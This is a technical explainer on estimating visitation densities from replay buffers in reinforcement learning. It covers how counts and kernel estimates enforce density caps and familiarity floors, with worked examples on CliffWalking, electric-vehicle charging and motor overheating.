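# Estimating visitation densities from a replay buffer: counts, kernels, mixtures and normalising flows under safety limits

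## Visitation densities, replay buffers and density limits

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. As it learns, it usually stores its past experience in a replay buffer. Researchers can use the buffer to estimate the visitation density, which is how often the agent ends up in each situation. They count visits, smooth over the stored samples, or fit a probability model to them. Some safety limits apply directly to this density, so a program can enforce them only as well as it can estimate the density. For example, an engineer may want a motor to run hot only rarely, or a robot to stay in conditions that resemble its training data.

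Suppose a warehouse robot is always in one of two states, the aisle or the charging bay. At each time step it picks one of two actions, stay or move, and both always succeed. A policy gives the probability $\pi(a|s)$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$. The robot starts in the aisle, and its policy is to move from the aisle to the bay with probability 0.25 and back with probability 0.5. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, gives step $t$ a weight of $\gamma^t$, so later steps count for less. With $\gamma = 0.8$, step 10 weighs about a tenth as much as step 0.

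### The visitation density

For a given policy, the visitation density of a state $s$ is

$$d(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t P(s_t = s),$$

where $P(s_t = s)$ is the probability that the agent is in $s$ at time $t$. Many authors call the same object the occupancy measure. The weights $\gamma^t$ add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the factor in front turns the sum into a weighted average over time, and $d$ into a probability distribution. There is a more tangible way to read it. Let the robot run, and before every step end the run with probability $1-\gamma$. Then $d(s)$ is the probability that the run ends in $s$. Barakat, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Scalable General Utility Reinforcement Learning*, describe this procedure as a way of drawing states from $d$.

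The density also satisfies a recursive equation. In the notation of De Cooman and Suykens (2024), in *A Dual Perspective of Reinforcement Learning for Imposing Policy Constraints*, it reads

$$d(s) = (1-\gamma)\,\iota(s) + \gamma\sum_{s',a'} d(s')\,\pi(a'|s')\,\tau(s|s',a'),$$

where $\iota(s)$ is the probability of starting in $s$ and $\tau(s|s',a')$ the probability that action $a'$ leads from $s'$ to $s$. A state gets its density partly from runs that begin there and partly from the states that lead into it. For the robot this gives $d(\text{bay}) = 0.8\,[0.25\,d(\text{aisle}) + 0.5\,d(\text{bay})]$. Since the two densities add up to 1, the solution is 0.75 for the aisle and 0.25 for the bay. The density of a state-action pair follows by multiplication, $p(s,a) = d(s)\,\pi(a|s)$, so the pair "in the aisle, move" has density $0.75 \times 0.25 = 0.1875$.

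With two states and known transition probabilities, the equation can be solved directly. A learning agent normally does not know $\tau$, and the equation is awkward to solve from experience because it sums over the states the agent may have come from. The equations for expected reward instead use the next state, which the agent can observe. Barakat and colleagues give this difference as one reason the density is harder to learn than a value function (the expected future reward from each state).

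When states are continuous, like the angle and speed of a pendulum, the probability of visiting any exact state is normally zero. The definition then applies to regions, as in the survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), and the density is probability per unit of volume. This density can exceed 1 and depends on the units. Recording an angle in degrees instead of radians divides the density by about 57, so a threshold on a continuous density means little without its units.

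The factor $(1-\gamma)$ can cause a similar mistake, because some papers omit it. *Density Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Qin, Chen and Fan, 2021) defines the density as the bare sum and adds in a footnote that it need not integrate to 1. Under that definition the robot's densities are 3.75 and 1.25, five times the values above. Barakat and colleagues use the normalised form in their main text and the bare sum in an appendix. The policy is the same under either convention, but every limit changes. A cap of 0.3 on the bay becomes 1.5, and at $\gamma = 0.99$ the two scales differ by a factor of 100. Copying a threshold into code that uses the other convention makes the limit either far too loose or impossible to meet. From here on, $d(s)$ always includes the factor.

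### What the buffer holds

A replay buffer stores transitions $(s_t, a_t, r_t, s_{t+1})$, each consisting of a state, the action taken there, the reward and the next state. Some versions also mark the end of an episode, as in the tutorial *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The agent trains on small random batches from the buffer because consecutive transitions are too similar, which can make training unstable. Fujita (2025), in *Experience Replay with Random Reshuffling*, describes the typical design as a fixed-capacity queue in which new transitions overwrite the oldest ones once it is full. Fujita's experiments on Atari games used a capacity of one million transitions and batches of 32.

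The behaviour policy is the policy that collected the data, and it may differ from the policy now in training. In practice, the buffer holds data from many behaviour policies, because the agent keeps changing while the buffer fills. *DisCor* (2020), which proposes a correction to the distribution of training samples, models the buffer after $k$ iterations as the unweighted average of the visitation densities of all the policies so far. A buffer that discards its oldest entries still holds a mixture, but of fewer and more recent policies.

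Uniform sampling also ignores the discount. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch*, show that as data accumulate under a fixed policy, the state frequencies in the buffer converge to an undiscounted distribution, not to $d$. They study buffers that hold only the current policy's data, but uniform draws from a replay buffer also omit the weights $\gamma^t$. In the long run, the warehouse robot spends a third of its time in the bay, but its discounted density there is a quarter. De Cooman and Suykens assume that stored states follow the discounted density of the behaviour policy, which is convenient but not strictly true of uniform draws.

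Wang and colleagues prove that the gap shrinks at least linearly as $\gamma$ approaches 1. For the robot at $\gamma = 0.99$, the density of the bay is 0.329, close to a third. Weighting each stored visit by $\gamma^t$ would correct the error at any $\gamma$, but this requires the time step of each visit, which the standard transition does not include.

The mixture of old policies is probably the larger worry. If half the robot's buffer came from an earlier policy that never entered the bay, the bay would make up a sixth of the stored states. A cap of 0.2 would then look satisfied even though the current policy, at 0.25, violates it. Sampling recent transitions more often would help. In *When Does Non-Uniform Replay Matter in Reinforcement Learning?*, Korniak, Czarnecki and colleagues (2026) recommend a sampler of this kind when the agent reuses each transition only a few times, though they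 measured how fast agents learn, not the accuracy of density estimates. They also note that uniform sampling from a first-in first-out buffer is still a common default.

### Why averages need only samples and limits need values

For most purposes in reinforcement learning, the density itself is not needed. The average reward of a policy is an expectation under $p(s,a)$, so the mean reward in a suitable sample estimates it directly. Barakat and colleagues explain that samples are enough here because expected return is a linear function of the density. When the objective is nonlinear, for instance when the agent should spread its visits as evenly as possible, the algorithm needs an estimate of the density.

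A density limit on a single state can be written as a limit on an average cost. If a cost equals 1 in the charging bay and 0 elsewhere, its average is exactly $d(\text{bay})$, and ordinary methods for limiting an average cost apply. Qin and colleagues grant this for a single state, but argue that limiting each state separately requires a separate cost and a separate value function for each, which means infinitely many in a continuous space.

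I would be a mistake to think that more data alone solves the continuous case.

Estimating density by counting exact visits would be a mistake in a continuous state space, because stored states practically never repeat. In a buffer of N states, the share of samples at any exact point is either zero or 1/N, whatever the true density is. An estimator therefore needs a rule for using stored states to estimate the density at nearby states, and estimators differ in the rule they use.

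### Density caps and familiarity floors

A density cap, $d(s) \le d_{\max}(s)$, limits how often a policy may visit a state $s$. Chen and Ames (2019), in *Duality between density function and value function*, formulated safety limits on densities in optimal control, and Qin and colleagues applied the idea to reinforcement learning. One of their examples limits how many electric vehicles gather at each charging station, and another limits how often a motor enters high-temperature states. The agent may enter a capped state, but the learning algorithm discourages excess visits by subtracting a penalty from the reward there.

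Some caps are impossible to meet. De Cooman and Suykens point out that because $d$ sums to 1, caps on all the states must sum to at least 1. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, because the environment also restricts what a policy can do. The warehouse robot always starts in the aisle, so by the recursive equation the aisle has a density of at least $1-\gamma = 0.2$ under any policy. No policy can meet a cap of 0.1 on the aisle, even if the bay has no cap.

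A familiarity floor restricts the agent to states or actions whose density in the stored data exceeds a threshold. In *Lyapunov Density Models*, Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022) count a state-action pair as in-distribution if $P(s,a) > c$, where $P$ is the distribution that generated the training data. They use this condition because a learned model predicts reliably only near its data. Farther out, a controller may choose an action because the model wrongly predicts a good result. They concede that high density does not guarantee an accurate model, but defend the condition as simple and widely used. The floor guards only against errors caused by unfamiliarity, so it does not exclude dangerous states that are common in the data.

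A density cap applies to the visits of the policy now in training, so transitions from older policies distort the estimate. A density floor applies to the data the model learned from, whichever policy collected it, so the estimate should include those older transitions. Underestimating the density can hide a violated cap, while overestimating it can let the agent past the floor into states unfamiliar to the model.

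### The density loss

Let $b(s)$ be the probability that a random draw from the buffer yields state $s$, and let $d(s;\theta)$ be a model of the density with adjustable parameters $\theta$. De Cooman and Suykens propose to train such a model by minimising the density loss

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b}\left[\log d(s;\theta)\right].$$

The loss is large when the model assigns low density to states that are common in the buffer. Minimising it is maximum-likelihood estimation, which picks the parameters under which the stored samples are most probable.

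To see what the minimum means, compare the loss with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two agree. For discrete states,

$$\mathrm{KL}[b\,\|\,d_\theta] = \sum_s b(s)\log\frac{b(s)}{d(s;\theta)} = -\sum_s b(s)\log d(s;\theta) + \sum_s b(s)\log b(s) = L(\theta) - H(b).$$

Here $H(b) = -\sum_s b(s)\log b(s)$ is the entropy of the buffer's distribution, a measure of its spread. It does not depend on $\theta$, so the parameters that minimise the loss also minimise the divergence from the buffer's distribution to the model. Because the model is fitted to $b$, even a perfect fit has the same faults as $b$, which includes data from old policies and omits the discount.

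In the simplest model, each state $s$ has its own table entry $\theta_s$, and the entries must be non-negative and sum to 1. If state $s$ occurs $n_s$ times among $n$ samples, the loss is $-\sum_s (n_s/n)\log\theta_s$. Adding a term $\lambda(\sum_s\theta_s - 1)$ to enforce the sum constraint and setting the derivative to zero gives $\theta_s = n_s/(n\lambda)$. Because the entries sum to 1, $\lambda$ must equal 1, so maximum likelihood for this model gives the same estimate as counting, the empirical frequency $n_s/n$.

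Suppose ten draws from the robot's buffer contain the aisle seven times and the bay three times. Using natural logarithms, the table (0.7, 0.3) has a loss of 0.611, an even split has a loss of 0.693, and the robot's true discounted density, (0.75, 0.25), has a loss of 0.617. The true density always has a higher loss than the observed frequencies unless the two match exactly. Barakat and colleagues give finite-sample guarantees for maximum likelihood, which bound how fast the gap between the estimate and the true density shrinks with more data.

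The loss grows without bound as the model's density at a stored state approaches zero, but it doesn't depend directly on the density where there are no samples. Density misplaced in those empty regions raises the loss only by leaving less for the stored states. A familiarity floor, however, depends most on the model's accuracy in those regions.

In a continuous space, integrals replace the sums. An unrestricted model could then lower the loss without limit by placing ever narrower spikes on the stored states, so every practical estimator restricts the shape of the density. A parametric estimator, such as a Gaussian mixture (a weighted sum of bell curves) or a normalising flow (an invertible neural network), fixes a family of densities in advance and fits a set number of parameters to the data. A non-parametric estimator, such as a kernel density estimator, keeps the samples and builds the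 density from a small bump on each, so its complexity grows with the data.

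## Counting visits in a grid world with a cliff

When an environment has only a few dozen states, the density model can be a table with one entry per state. De Cooman and Suykens test their density-capping method on such a grid and on a pendulum, whose continuous states call for a kernel estimate. On the grid, readers can work out the true densities by hand, so it is easy to see where counting goes wrong.

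### The grid and its caps

The experiment uses CliffWalking, a test environment from the software library Gymnasium. Its documentation page, *Cliff Walking*, describes a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner and has to reach the bottom-right corner. The ten squares between them are the cliff. At each step the agent moves up, right, down or left, and moves never fail. Each step earns a reward of -1, except that a step onto the cliff earns -100 and returns the agent to the start without ending the episode. The agent can therefore choose a move on only 37 squares, the 36 in the upper three rows and the start.

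The shortest safe route takes 13 steps: up one square, along the row just above the cliff and down to the goal. De Cooman and Suykens label two squares near the edge unstable and cap both at $d(s) \le \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. They also add two ridges and attach a cost to horizontal moves across them. The README for their code, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Dual Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), describes these limits as custom additions to Gymnasium's standard environment.

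### How DualCRL turns a cap into a penalty

Their method, DualCRL, attaches a multiplier $r_U(s) \ge 0$ to each capped state. Write $\bar r(s)$ for the average reward the policy earns in $s$. The policy tries to maximise, and the multipliers try to minimise, the quantity

$$\sum_s d(s)\,\bar r(s) \;-\; \sum_s r_U(s)\,\left[d(s) - d_{\max}(s)\right].$$

Optimising the policy is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward in state $s$ reduced by $r_U(s)$, so any standard algorithm works. The value function propagates the penalty to the moves that lead towards the capped state. The multipliers affect only the second sum. If a policy visits a state more often than the cap allows, raising $r_U(s)$ lowers the total, so the penalty grows until the visits no longer increase the penalised return. If the policy stays under the cap, the penalty shrinks towards zero. At the optimum, the penalty is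 nonzero only where the density equals its cap. If no policy can satisfy the cap, the penalty grows without limit.

The algorithm has to estimate the second sum from stored samples. Multiplying and dividing by $d(s)$ turns the sum into an average over visited states, and the buffer then supplies the states:

$$L_r = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim b}\left[r_U(s)\left(\frac{d_{\max}(s)}{\hat d(s)} - 1\right)\right].$$

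Here $\hat d(s)$ is the estimated density. De Cooman and Suykens write a reward loss of the same form for state-action pairs, with $p$ in place of $d$. Gradient descent on $L_r$ lowers each multiplier when the bracket is positive and raises it when the bracket is negative. If a step would make a multiplier negative, the algorithm sets it to zero.

Underestimating the density distorts the bracket more than overestimating it, because the bracket approaches -1 as the estimate grows but rises to infinity as the estimate shrinks towards zero. Suppose the cap is 0.01 and the true density is 0.02, so the policy visits the state twice as often as allowed. An accurate estimate gives $0.01/0.02 - 1 = -0.5$, and the penalty correctly rises. An estimate of 0.08, four times too high, gives -0.875, so the penalty rises faster. But an estimate of 0.005, four times too low, gives +1, and an estimate of 0.001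 gives +9. In both cases the penalty falls while the policy still exceeds the cap.

The damage also depends on how often the state appears in the training batches. The average gradient for a state is $b(s)\,(d_{\max}(s)/\hat d(s) - 1)$. If the estimate matches the state's frequency in the buffer, this simplifies to $d_{\max}(s) - \hat d(s)$, which can never exceed the cap, so the huge values of the bracket are harmless on average. They can do harm when the estimate is below that frequency. With $b(s) = 0.02$, a cap of 0.01 and an estimate of 0.005, the average gradient is +0.02, where an accurate estimate would give -0.01. The penalty then falls twice as fast as it should rise.

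Qin and colleagues use the difference between estimated density and cap instead of the ratio. In each round, they change each multiplier by a step size times this difference, so even an estimate of zero lowers the multiplier by at most the step size times the cap.

DualCRL can also limit the probability of an action within a state, and this may not require an estimate of the visitation density. For an upper limit $\pi_U(a|s)$, the bracket becomes $\hat d(s)\,\pi_U(a|s)/\hat p(s,a) - 1$. If the algorithm computes $\hat p(s,a)$ as $\hat d(s)\,\pi(a|s)$, the density cancels and leaves $\pi_U(a|s)/\pi(a|s) - 1$. De Cooman and Suykens try limits of this type in a second run on the grid. They first have the agent imitate a teacher that keeps far from the cliff, and they require the agent to move down with probability above 0.5 from most squares in the top row. By 50,000 steps the agent has left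 the teacher's route for a shorter one nearer the edge.

### What the agent learned

The run with the unstable squares stores up to 10,000 transitions, draws batches of 32 and uses $\gamma = 0.99$. After 20,000 steps, the learned policy goes around both unstable squares and both ridges, and the map of estimated densities shows the same pattern. After 50,000 steps, the value function assigns clearly lower values to moves into the capped squares, including moves from their neighbours. The ridge costs do not affect vertical moves.

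This is good evidence that the penalty works, but weak evidence about the density estimate. The start is fixed and moves never fail, so any square the learned route bypasses has a true density of exactly zero under that route. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether the estimate can separate a density slightly above $\epsilon$ from one slightly below. The required penalty is also small. If an unstable square lies in the row just above the cliff, going around it through the next row up takes 15 steps instead of 13, so a penalty of about 2 is enough to make the detour worthwhile.

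A cap above zero would permit some crossings. If the cap is 0.01 and the density is the share of steps spent on the square, an agent could take the short route in about one episode out of seven and the detour in the rest. The version of DualCRL in this run cannot learn such a mixture. De Cooman and Suykens note that it produces a deterministic policy, while the best policy under constraints may have to be random. They recommend their other version, which trains an explicit policy, when it is unclear whether a deterministic policy is enough.

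The learning rates also matter. The authors advise updating the density model faster than the policy, so that the estimate keeps up with the agent's behaviour. If the penalties change too slowly, the agent keeps violating the cap for many iterations, but if they change too quickly, they can overshoot before the value function has adjusted to them.

### Discounted counting

For small sets of states, De Cooman and Suykens suggest "(discounted) counting" of visits. Qin and colleagues spell out a procedure. With the factor $(1-\gamma)$ included, it runs as follows:

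1. Run the current policy for $N$ episodes and record the time step of every visit.
2. Set $\hat d(s) = 0$ for every state.
3. For each visit to a state $s$ at time $j$ of an episode, add $(1-\gamma)\gamma^j/N$ to $\hat d(s)$.

A visit at the start of a run adds $(1-\gamma)/N$, and later visits add less. If the environment never ends and the program stops each run after $H$ steps, the entries add up to $1-\gamma^H$ instead of 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, runs of 100 steps miss 37% of the density, and runs must last 459 steps to miss less than 1%. This truncation can only lower the estimates, so a policy can exceed a cap while its estimate stays below it. *Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2023) describes the counting estimate as an estimate of the truncated density, and offers an unbiased alternative that keeps one state-action pair from each run and averages over independent runs.

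Episodes that really do end need a convention for the terminal state. One option is to treat the goal as a state in which the agent stays forever. On the 13-step route at $\gamma = 0.99$, the goal then receives 88% of the density and the other squares share the remaining 12%. A square that the agent enters once per episode has a density of at most $1-\gamma = 0.01$, so a cap of 0.01 on it would never bind, even if the agent crossed it in every episode. Wang and colleagues instead leave out the terminal state and rescale the rest to sum to 1, which gives a square reached at step 5 a density of about 0.078. A replay buffer comes close to this second convention, because one stored transition in 13 starts from that square.

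### Why buffer frequencies differ from the density

A three-state corridor shows how far off a count can be when it ignores the discount. The agent starts in the first state, moves to the second, then to the third, and stays there. The discount is $\gamma = 0.5$, and the buffer holds ten steps.

| State | Visits in ten steps | Share of the buffer | Density $d(s)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
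| Second | 1 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Third | 8 | 0.8 | 0.25 |

Leaving out the discount hides violations early in an episode and produces false ones later. For example, a cap of 0.3 on the first state looks satisfied although the policy violates it, and the same cap on the third state looks violated although the policy meets it.

The corridor exaggerates the problem because half of the weight falls on the first step. On the cliff grid, the last step of the 13-step route still has 89% of the weight of the first. The error should be larger early in training, when the agent wanders and an episode can last hundreds of steps, because step 300 has only 5% of the weight of the first.

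Weighting each visit by $\gamma^t$ corrects the error but gives late transitions almost no influence, so the estimate relies on fewer samples. Wang and colleagues describe an alternative by Che and colleagues (2023), who collect transitions with their time steps and train a small network to predict the correction for each state. This gives less noisy results than direct weighting but requires training another model.

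Data from old policies is the other source of error. *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Hazan, Kakade and colleagues, 2018) uses the fact that a mixture of policies has a state distribution equal to the weighted average of the individual policies' distributions. If half of the data comes from a policy that visits a hazard 10% of the time and half from one that visits it 1% of the time, the hazard accounts for 5.5% of visits in the buffer, which matches neither policy. Old data hid a violation in the warehouse example, but it can also make a safe policy appear to break the limit. With a cap of 5%, an agent now following the safer policy would receive a growing penalty even though it visits the hazard only 1% of the time.

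The size of the buffer determines how long such an error lasts. Suppose the cap is 2% and the buffer holds 10,000 transitions, all from the 10% policy, when the agent switches to the 1% policy. Each new transition replaces an old one, so the buffer's frequency takes 8,889 steps to fall to 2%. The penalty keeps rising during those steps, even though the agent already complies. If the agent instead switches from 1% to 10%, the buffer hides the violation for the first 1,111 steps. Both delays are significant in a run of 50,000 steps.

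De Cooman and Suykens assume on-policy samples in their theory, meaning samples from the policy currently being trained. Their practical algorithm draws from a replay buffer, so their optimality results do not strictly apply to it. Qin and colleagues stay closer to the assumption by generating new experience with the current policy before every density estimate, which takes extra time in the environment. A less time-consuming compromise would be to count only the most recent transitions and leave the full buffer to the rest of the learning algorithm. Shrinking the buffer is not always an option. In the method of *Policy as Data* (2026), for example, the replayed data determine the policy, so deleting old transitions would change how the agent acts.

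### States the agent rarely visits

Suppose now that the samples are independent and come from exactly the right distribution. Counting can still fail on rare states, and those are often the ones under a cap. If a state has a true density of 0.002, the probability that 1,000 samples contain no visit to it is

$$(1 - 0.002)^{1000} \approx 0.135.$$

The count is therefore zero in 13.5% of such sets of 1,000 samples. With a cap of 0.001, the policy is at twice the permitted density, yet a single visit in 1,000 samples would put the estimate exactly at the cap. The chance of at most one visit is about 41%, and in those cases the count does not reveal the violation.

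A zero count affects the two penalty rules differently. Qin and colleagues update every entry in the table, so a state without visits counts as below its cap and its multiplier falls. DualCRL averages its loss over stored states, so a state missing from the buffer contributes nothing and its multiplier doesn't change. This is safer if the penalty is already high, but a penalty of zero stays at zero until a visit to that state is stored in the buffer. Zero counts can also cause a division by zero if the program estimates the density from one batch and updates the penalties with another.

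The error of a count falls slowly as data is added. For a density of 0.002, the typical error from 1,000 samples is about 71% of the true value. Reducing it to 10% takes about 50,000 independent samples, as many as there are steps in the whole CliffWalking run. A guarantee on absolute error may not help much either. The exploration algorithm of Hazan and colleagues requires an estimate within a fixed distance of the true density in every state, and a distance of 0.002 would permit an estimate of zero here. DualCRL divides by the estimate, so the error must be small relative to the density.

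A more cautious program could compare the cap with an upper confidence limit instead of the raw frequency. After 1,000 independent samples without a visit, the 95% upper limit on the density is about 0.003. Supporting a cap of 0.001 at the same confidence level would take about 3,000 such samples. Larger state spaces leave more entries at zero, which is one reason to replace counts with learned models.

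Stored transitions are not independent either. If the agent stays for five steps each time it enters the rare state, 1,000 consecutive steps contain an average of 0.4 separate entries instead of 2. If entries occur at random, the chance of seeing none is about 67%.

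## Kernel estimates for vehicle routing and motor control

For continuous states, such as motor temperature, Qin and colleagues replace the discounted count with a kernel density estimator (KDE), which sums small bumps placed on every stored state. The smoothing causes predictable errors, so an engineer can often tell in advance whether a given limit will lead to false alarms or missed violations.

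### Turning density limits into rewards

Their method, Density Constrained Reinforcement Learning (DCRL), relies on a duality between densities and Q functions. The Q function $Q(s,a)$ is the discounted reward an agent can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following its policy. Averaging it over the first state and action gives the expected return. Multiplying each state's density by its reward, summing over all states and dividing by $1-\gamma$ gives the same number. For example, if the warehouse robot earns 1 for each step in the charging bay, its expected discounted reward from the aisle is 1.25. The density of the bay is 0.25, and dividing it by $1-\gamma = 0.2$ also gives 1.25.

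Limits are easy to write in terms of densities, while most learning algorithms work with Q functions. Qin and colleagues allow each state an upper limit with a multiplier $\sigma_+(s)$ and a lower limit with a multiplier $\sigma_-(s)$. The penalised return then contains the density of each state multiplied by $r + \sigma_- - \sigma_+$, plus terms that do not depend on the policy. The matching Q function satisfies

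$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \sigma_-(s) - \sigma_+(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q(s',a')\right],$$

where $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action. An upper limit therefore acts as a penalty on the reward, as in DualCRL, and a lower limit as a bonus. The training loop alternates between the policy and the multipliers:

1. Set all multipliers to zero and collect experience with a random policy.
2. Adjust the stored rewards by the multipliers and train the policy on them.
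3. Run the new policy and estimate its density $\hat d$ from the new experience.
4. Update the multipliers with step size $\alpha$:

$$\sigma_+ \leftarrow \max\left(0,\ \sigma_+ + \alpha\,[\hat d - d_{\max}]\right), \qquad \sigma_- \leftarrow \max\left(0,\ \sigma_- + \alpha\,[d_{\min} - \hat d]\right).$$

5. Repeat from step 2 until the density respects every limit and each multiplier is zero unless the density sits exactly at its limit.

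These stopping rules are the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions of optimisation theory. Qin and colleagues prove that when these conditions hold, the best policy for the adjusted rewards is also the best policy for the original problem with its limits.

In a continuous space the program cannot store a multiplier for every state. It updates the multipliers at a set of sampled states and interpolates linearly between them, so a narrow peak in density between two sampled states may go unpenalised. The right step size $\alpha$ also depends on whether the densities include the factor $(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the same $\alpha$ changes the multipliers 100 times as fast without that factor.

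Qin and colleagues tested the update in step 4 on a delivery network in which vans must visit every service point often enough. They compared it with a search that draws many sets of multipliers at random and refines the ones with the smallest violations. With 10 service points and a minimum density of 0.1, the loop took 1.35 seconds and the search took 164 seconds. With 100 points and a minimum of 0.5, the loop took 154 seconds, and the search found no valid policy within its 600-second limit. That minimum is possible with 100 points only because the densities need not sum to 1.

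The multipliers begin at zero, so the first policy is trained without any penalty for exceeding the limits. Qin and colleagues report occasional violations in the early iterations and do not guarantee that the limits hold during training. Such violations are acceptable in a simulator, but a real motor could overheat before the penalty grows large enough to prevent it.

### How a kernel estimator works

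Let $X_1, \dots, X_n$ be independent samples of a state with $D$ variables. The estimator in Chen (2017), *A Tutorial on Kernel Density Estimation and Recent Advances*, is

$$\hat p(x) = \frac{1}{n h^D}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K\!\left(\frac{x - X_i}{h}\right).$$

The kernel $K$ sets the shape of the bumps, and the bandwidth $h$ sets their width. Suppose a buffer holds three temperatures, 60, 62 and 70 degrees, and the program uses a Gaussian kernel with a bandwidth of 2 degrees. At 61 degrees the estimate is 0.117 per degree, almost all of it from the two nearby samples. At 66 degrees it is 0.019, although the buffer contains no sample there.

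A kernel is normally symmetric, integrates to 1 and falls to zero away from its centre. Besides the Gaussian, common choices are a flat block and the Epanechnikov kernel, an upside-down parabola that gives the lowest mean squared error in large samples. Chen notes that the kernel's shape matters little compared with the bandwidth.

For visitation densities, each bump also needs a discount. With $N$ episodes, and $s_{ij}$ the state at time $j$ of episode $i$, the estimate of Qin and colleagues, with the factor $(1-\gamma)$ included, is

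$$\hat d(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j}\gamma^j K_h(s - s_{ij}),$$

where $K_h$ is the kernel scaled to bandwidth $h$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, even an endless episode of independent states would reduce the noise only as much as 199 equally weighted samples.

The bandwidth trades one kind of error against another. In one dimension, the average estimate over many data sets is $\int K(y)\,p(x+hy)\,dy$, a local average of the true density $p$ around $x$. Expanding $p$ around $x$ gives a term for its slope, which cancels because the kernel is symmetric, and a term for its curvature, which remains. Chen (2025), in *Lecture 6*, derives the leading terms:

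$$\text{bias} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}h^2 p''(x)\int y^2K(y)\,dy, \qquad \text{variance} \approx \frac{p(x)}{nh}\int K(y)^2\,dy.$$

The estimate is too low on average at a peak, where $p''$ is negative, and too high in a valley or far out in a tail, where $p''$ is positive. Narrower bumps reduce this bias, but they increase random error because fewer samples contribute to the estimate at each point. With 1,000 samples, a true density of 1 and a Gaussian kernel, the formula gives a typical random error of about 5% at a bandwidth of 0.1 and 17% at 0.01.

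In $D$ dimensions the squared bias grows like $h^4$ and the variance like $1/(nh^D)$. The best compromise is a bandwidth $h$ proportional to $n^{-1/(4+D)}$, which gives a mean squared error of order $n^{-4/(4+D)}$. Chen's 2017 tutorial misprints the last exponent with a 2 in place of the 4, but the lecture notes do not. Reducing the mean squared error to a tenth takes about 32 times the data in 2 dimensions, 316 times in 6 and a million times in 20. Reducing the typical error to a tenth takes the squares of those numbers, because the mean squared error must then fall by a factor of 100.

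The course notes *The curse of dimensionality* express the same rate as sample sizes. If 100 samples are enough in one dimension, the same accuracy takes 631 in three dimensions and 10,000 in six, ignoring differences in the constants. More samples are needed because a neighbourhood of fixed width contains a smaller share of the data as the dimension grows. An interval of length 0.2 inside $[0,1]$ contains a fifth of uniformly distributed samples, but a six-dimensional cube with sides of 0.2 contains only 0.0064% of them, which is fewer than one on average in a set of 10,000.

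### Charging stations and hot motors

The vehicle task uses a road map of Manhattan with 1,024 intersections and 137 charging stations. A simulated electric vehicle starts at a random intersection and chooses a direction at each one it reaches. At a station it also chooses how long to charge. It earns a reward of 10 for reaching its goal and loses reward in proportion to the distance it drives. Its state consists of two coordinates and the remaining charge. The task limits both the density of low-charge states and the density of vehicles at each station. These limits conflict because charging for longer makes low charge less likely but crowds the stations.

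Qin and colleagues accumulate the density over 2,000 episodes and treat these as 2,000 vehicles. If 1% of the vehicles stop at a station once each, it gets about 20 visits, with a typical sampling error of 4 or 5. A cap only slightly above the true density would be hard to check with so few visits, even without smoothing.

The experiments compare DCRL with three methods that limit an average cost. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) makes small policy updates that respect the limit. Its projection-based variant, PCPO, first improves the reward and then moves the policy back towards the permitted set. Reward Constrained Policy Optimization (RCPO) subtracts a cost from the reward, weighted by a multiplier that it adjusts. Averaged over 10 trials, all four methods met the limit on charge, but only DCRL kept the stations below their caps. It also earned the highest reward.

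The baselines were at some disadvantage because the density limits were translated into cost limits for them. A limit on the total cost over many stations can be met even when one station is overcrowded. In the paper's five standard control tasks, DCRL had the disadvantage instead, because the limits were originally on costs and were translated into density limits for it. DCRL still generally earned more reward within the limits, although it trailed PCPO for the first 400 iterations on a task in which a simulated ant follows a circle.

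In the motor task, the agent must make a motor follow a changing target speed without overheating. The six state variables are speed, torque, current, voltage, temperature and target speed. The agent sets the duty cycle, which controls the power, and its reward falls as the gap between actual and target speed grows. The density limit applies to high temperatures. DCRL again earned the most reward of the compared methods while respecting the limit.

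In the recorded trajectories, the DCRL agent increased the power when the target speed rose, and the motor heated up. The agent then cut the power while the target was still high, let the motor cool and increased the power again. RCPO stopped increasing the power at high temperatures but did not reduce it, so the motor stayed hot, which violated the limit.

Chen shows that if the kernel is a product of one-dimensional kernels, integrating out all but one variable leaves an ordinary one-dimensional KDE. In the motor task, a program that only has to limit temperature therefore needs a density estimate for just one of the six state variables. Reducing the mean squared error to a tenth then takes about 18 times as much data, instead of 316 times. In the vehicle task, the locations are discrete, so only the charge needs smoothing. Both tasks may therefore be much easier than their state spaces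 suggest. However, Qin and colleagues report no bandwidth, so the size of the smoothing error in their results is unknown.

### False alarms at a wall, missed violations at a peak

Suppose a state variable is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and a physical stop prevents it from exceeding 1. A Gaussian bump centred just below 1 extends past the stop. With a bandwidth of 0.1, the share of the estimated density beyond 1 is

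$$\int_0^1 \Phi\!\left(-\frac{1-x}{0.1}\right)dx \approx \frac{0.1}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.04,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the limit allows 1% of visits beyond 1, the estimate shows a fourfold violation by an agent that has never crossed the line. The penalty then pushes the agent away from permitted states.

More data helps only if the bandwidth also shrinks. Leakage below 1% requires a bandwidth of about 0.025. At the optimal one-dimensional rate, dividing the bandwidth by four requires $4^5 = 1{,}024$ times as many samples. Chen's tutorial gives the bias at a jump in the density as order $h$ instead of $h^2$, and the leaked share also shrinks in proportion to $h$. But at the wall itself, half of the local average comes from the empty side at any bandwidth, so the ordinary estimate stays near 0.5 where the density just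 inside is 1. Chen mentions boundary kernels that reduce the bias.

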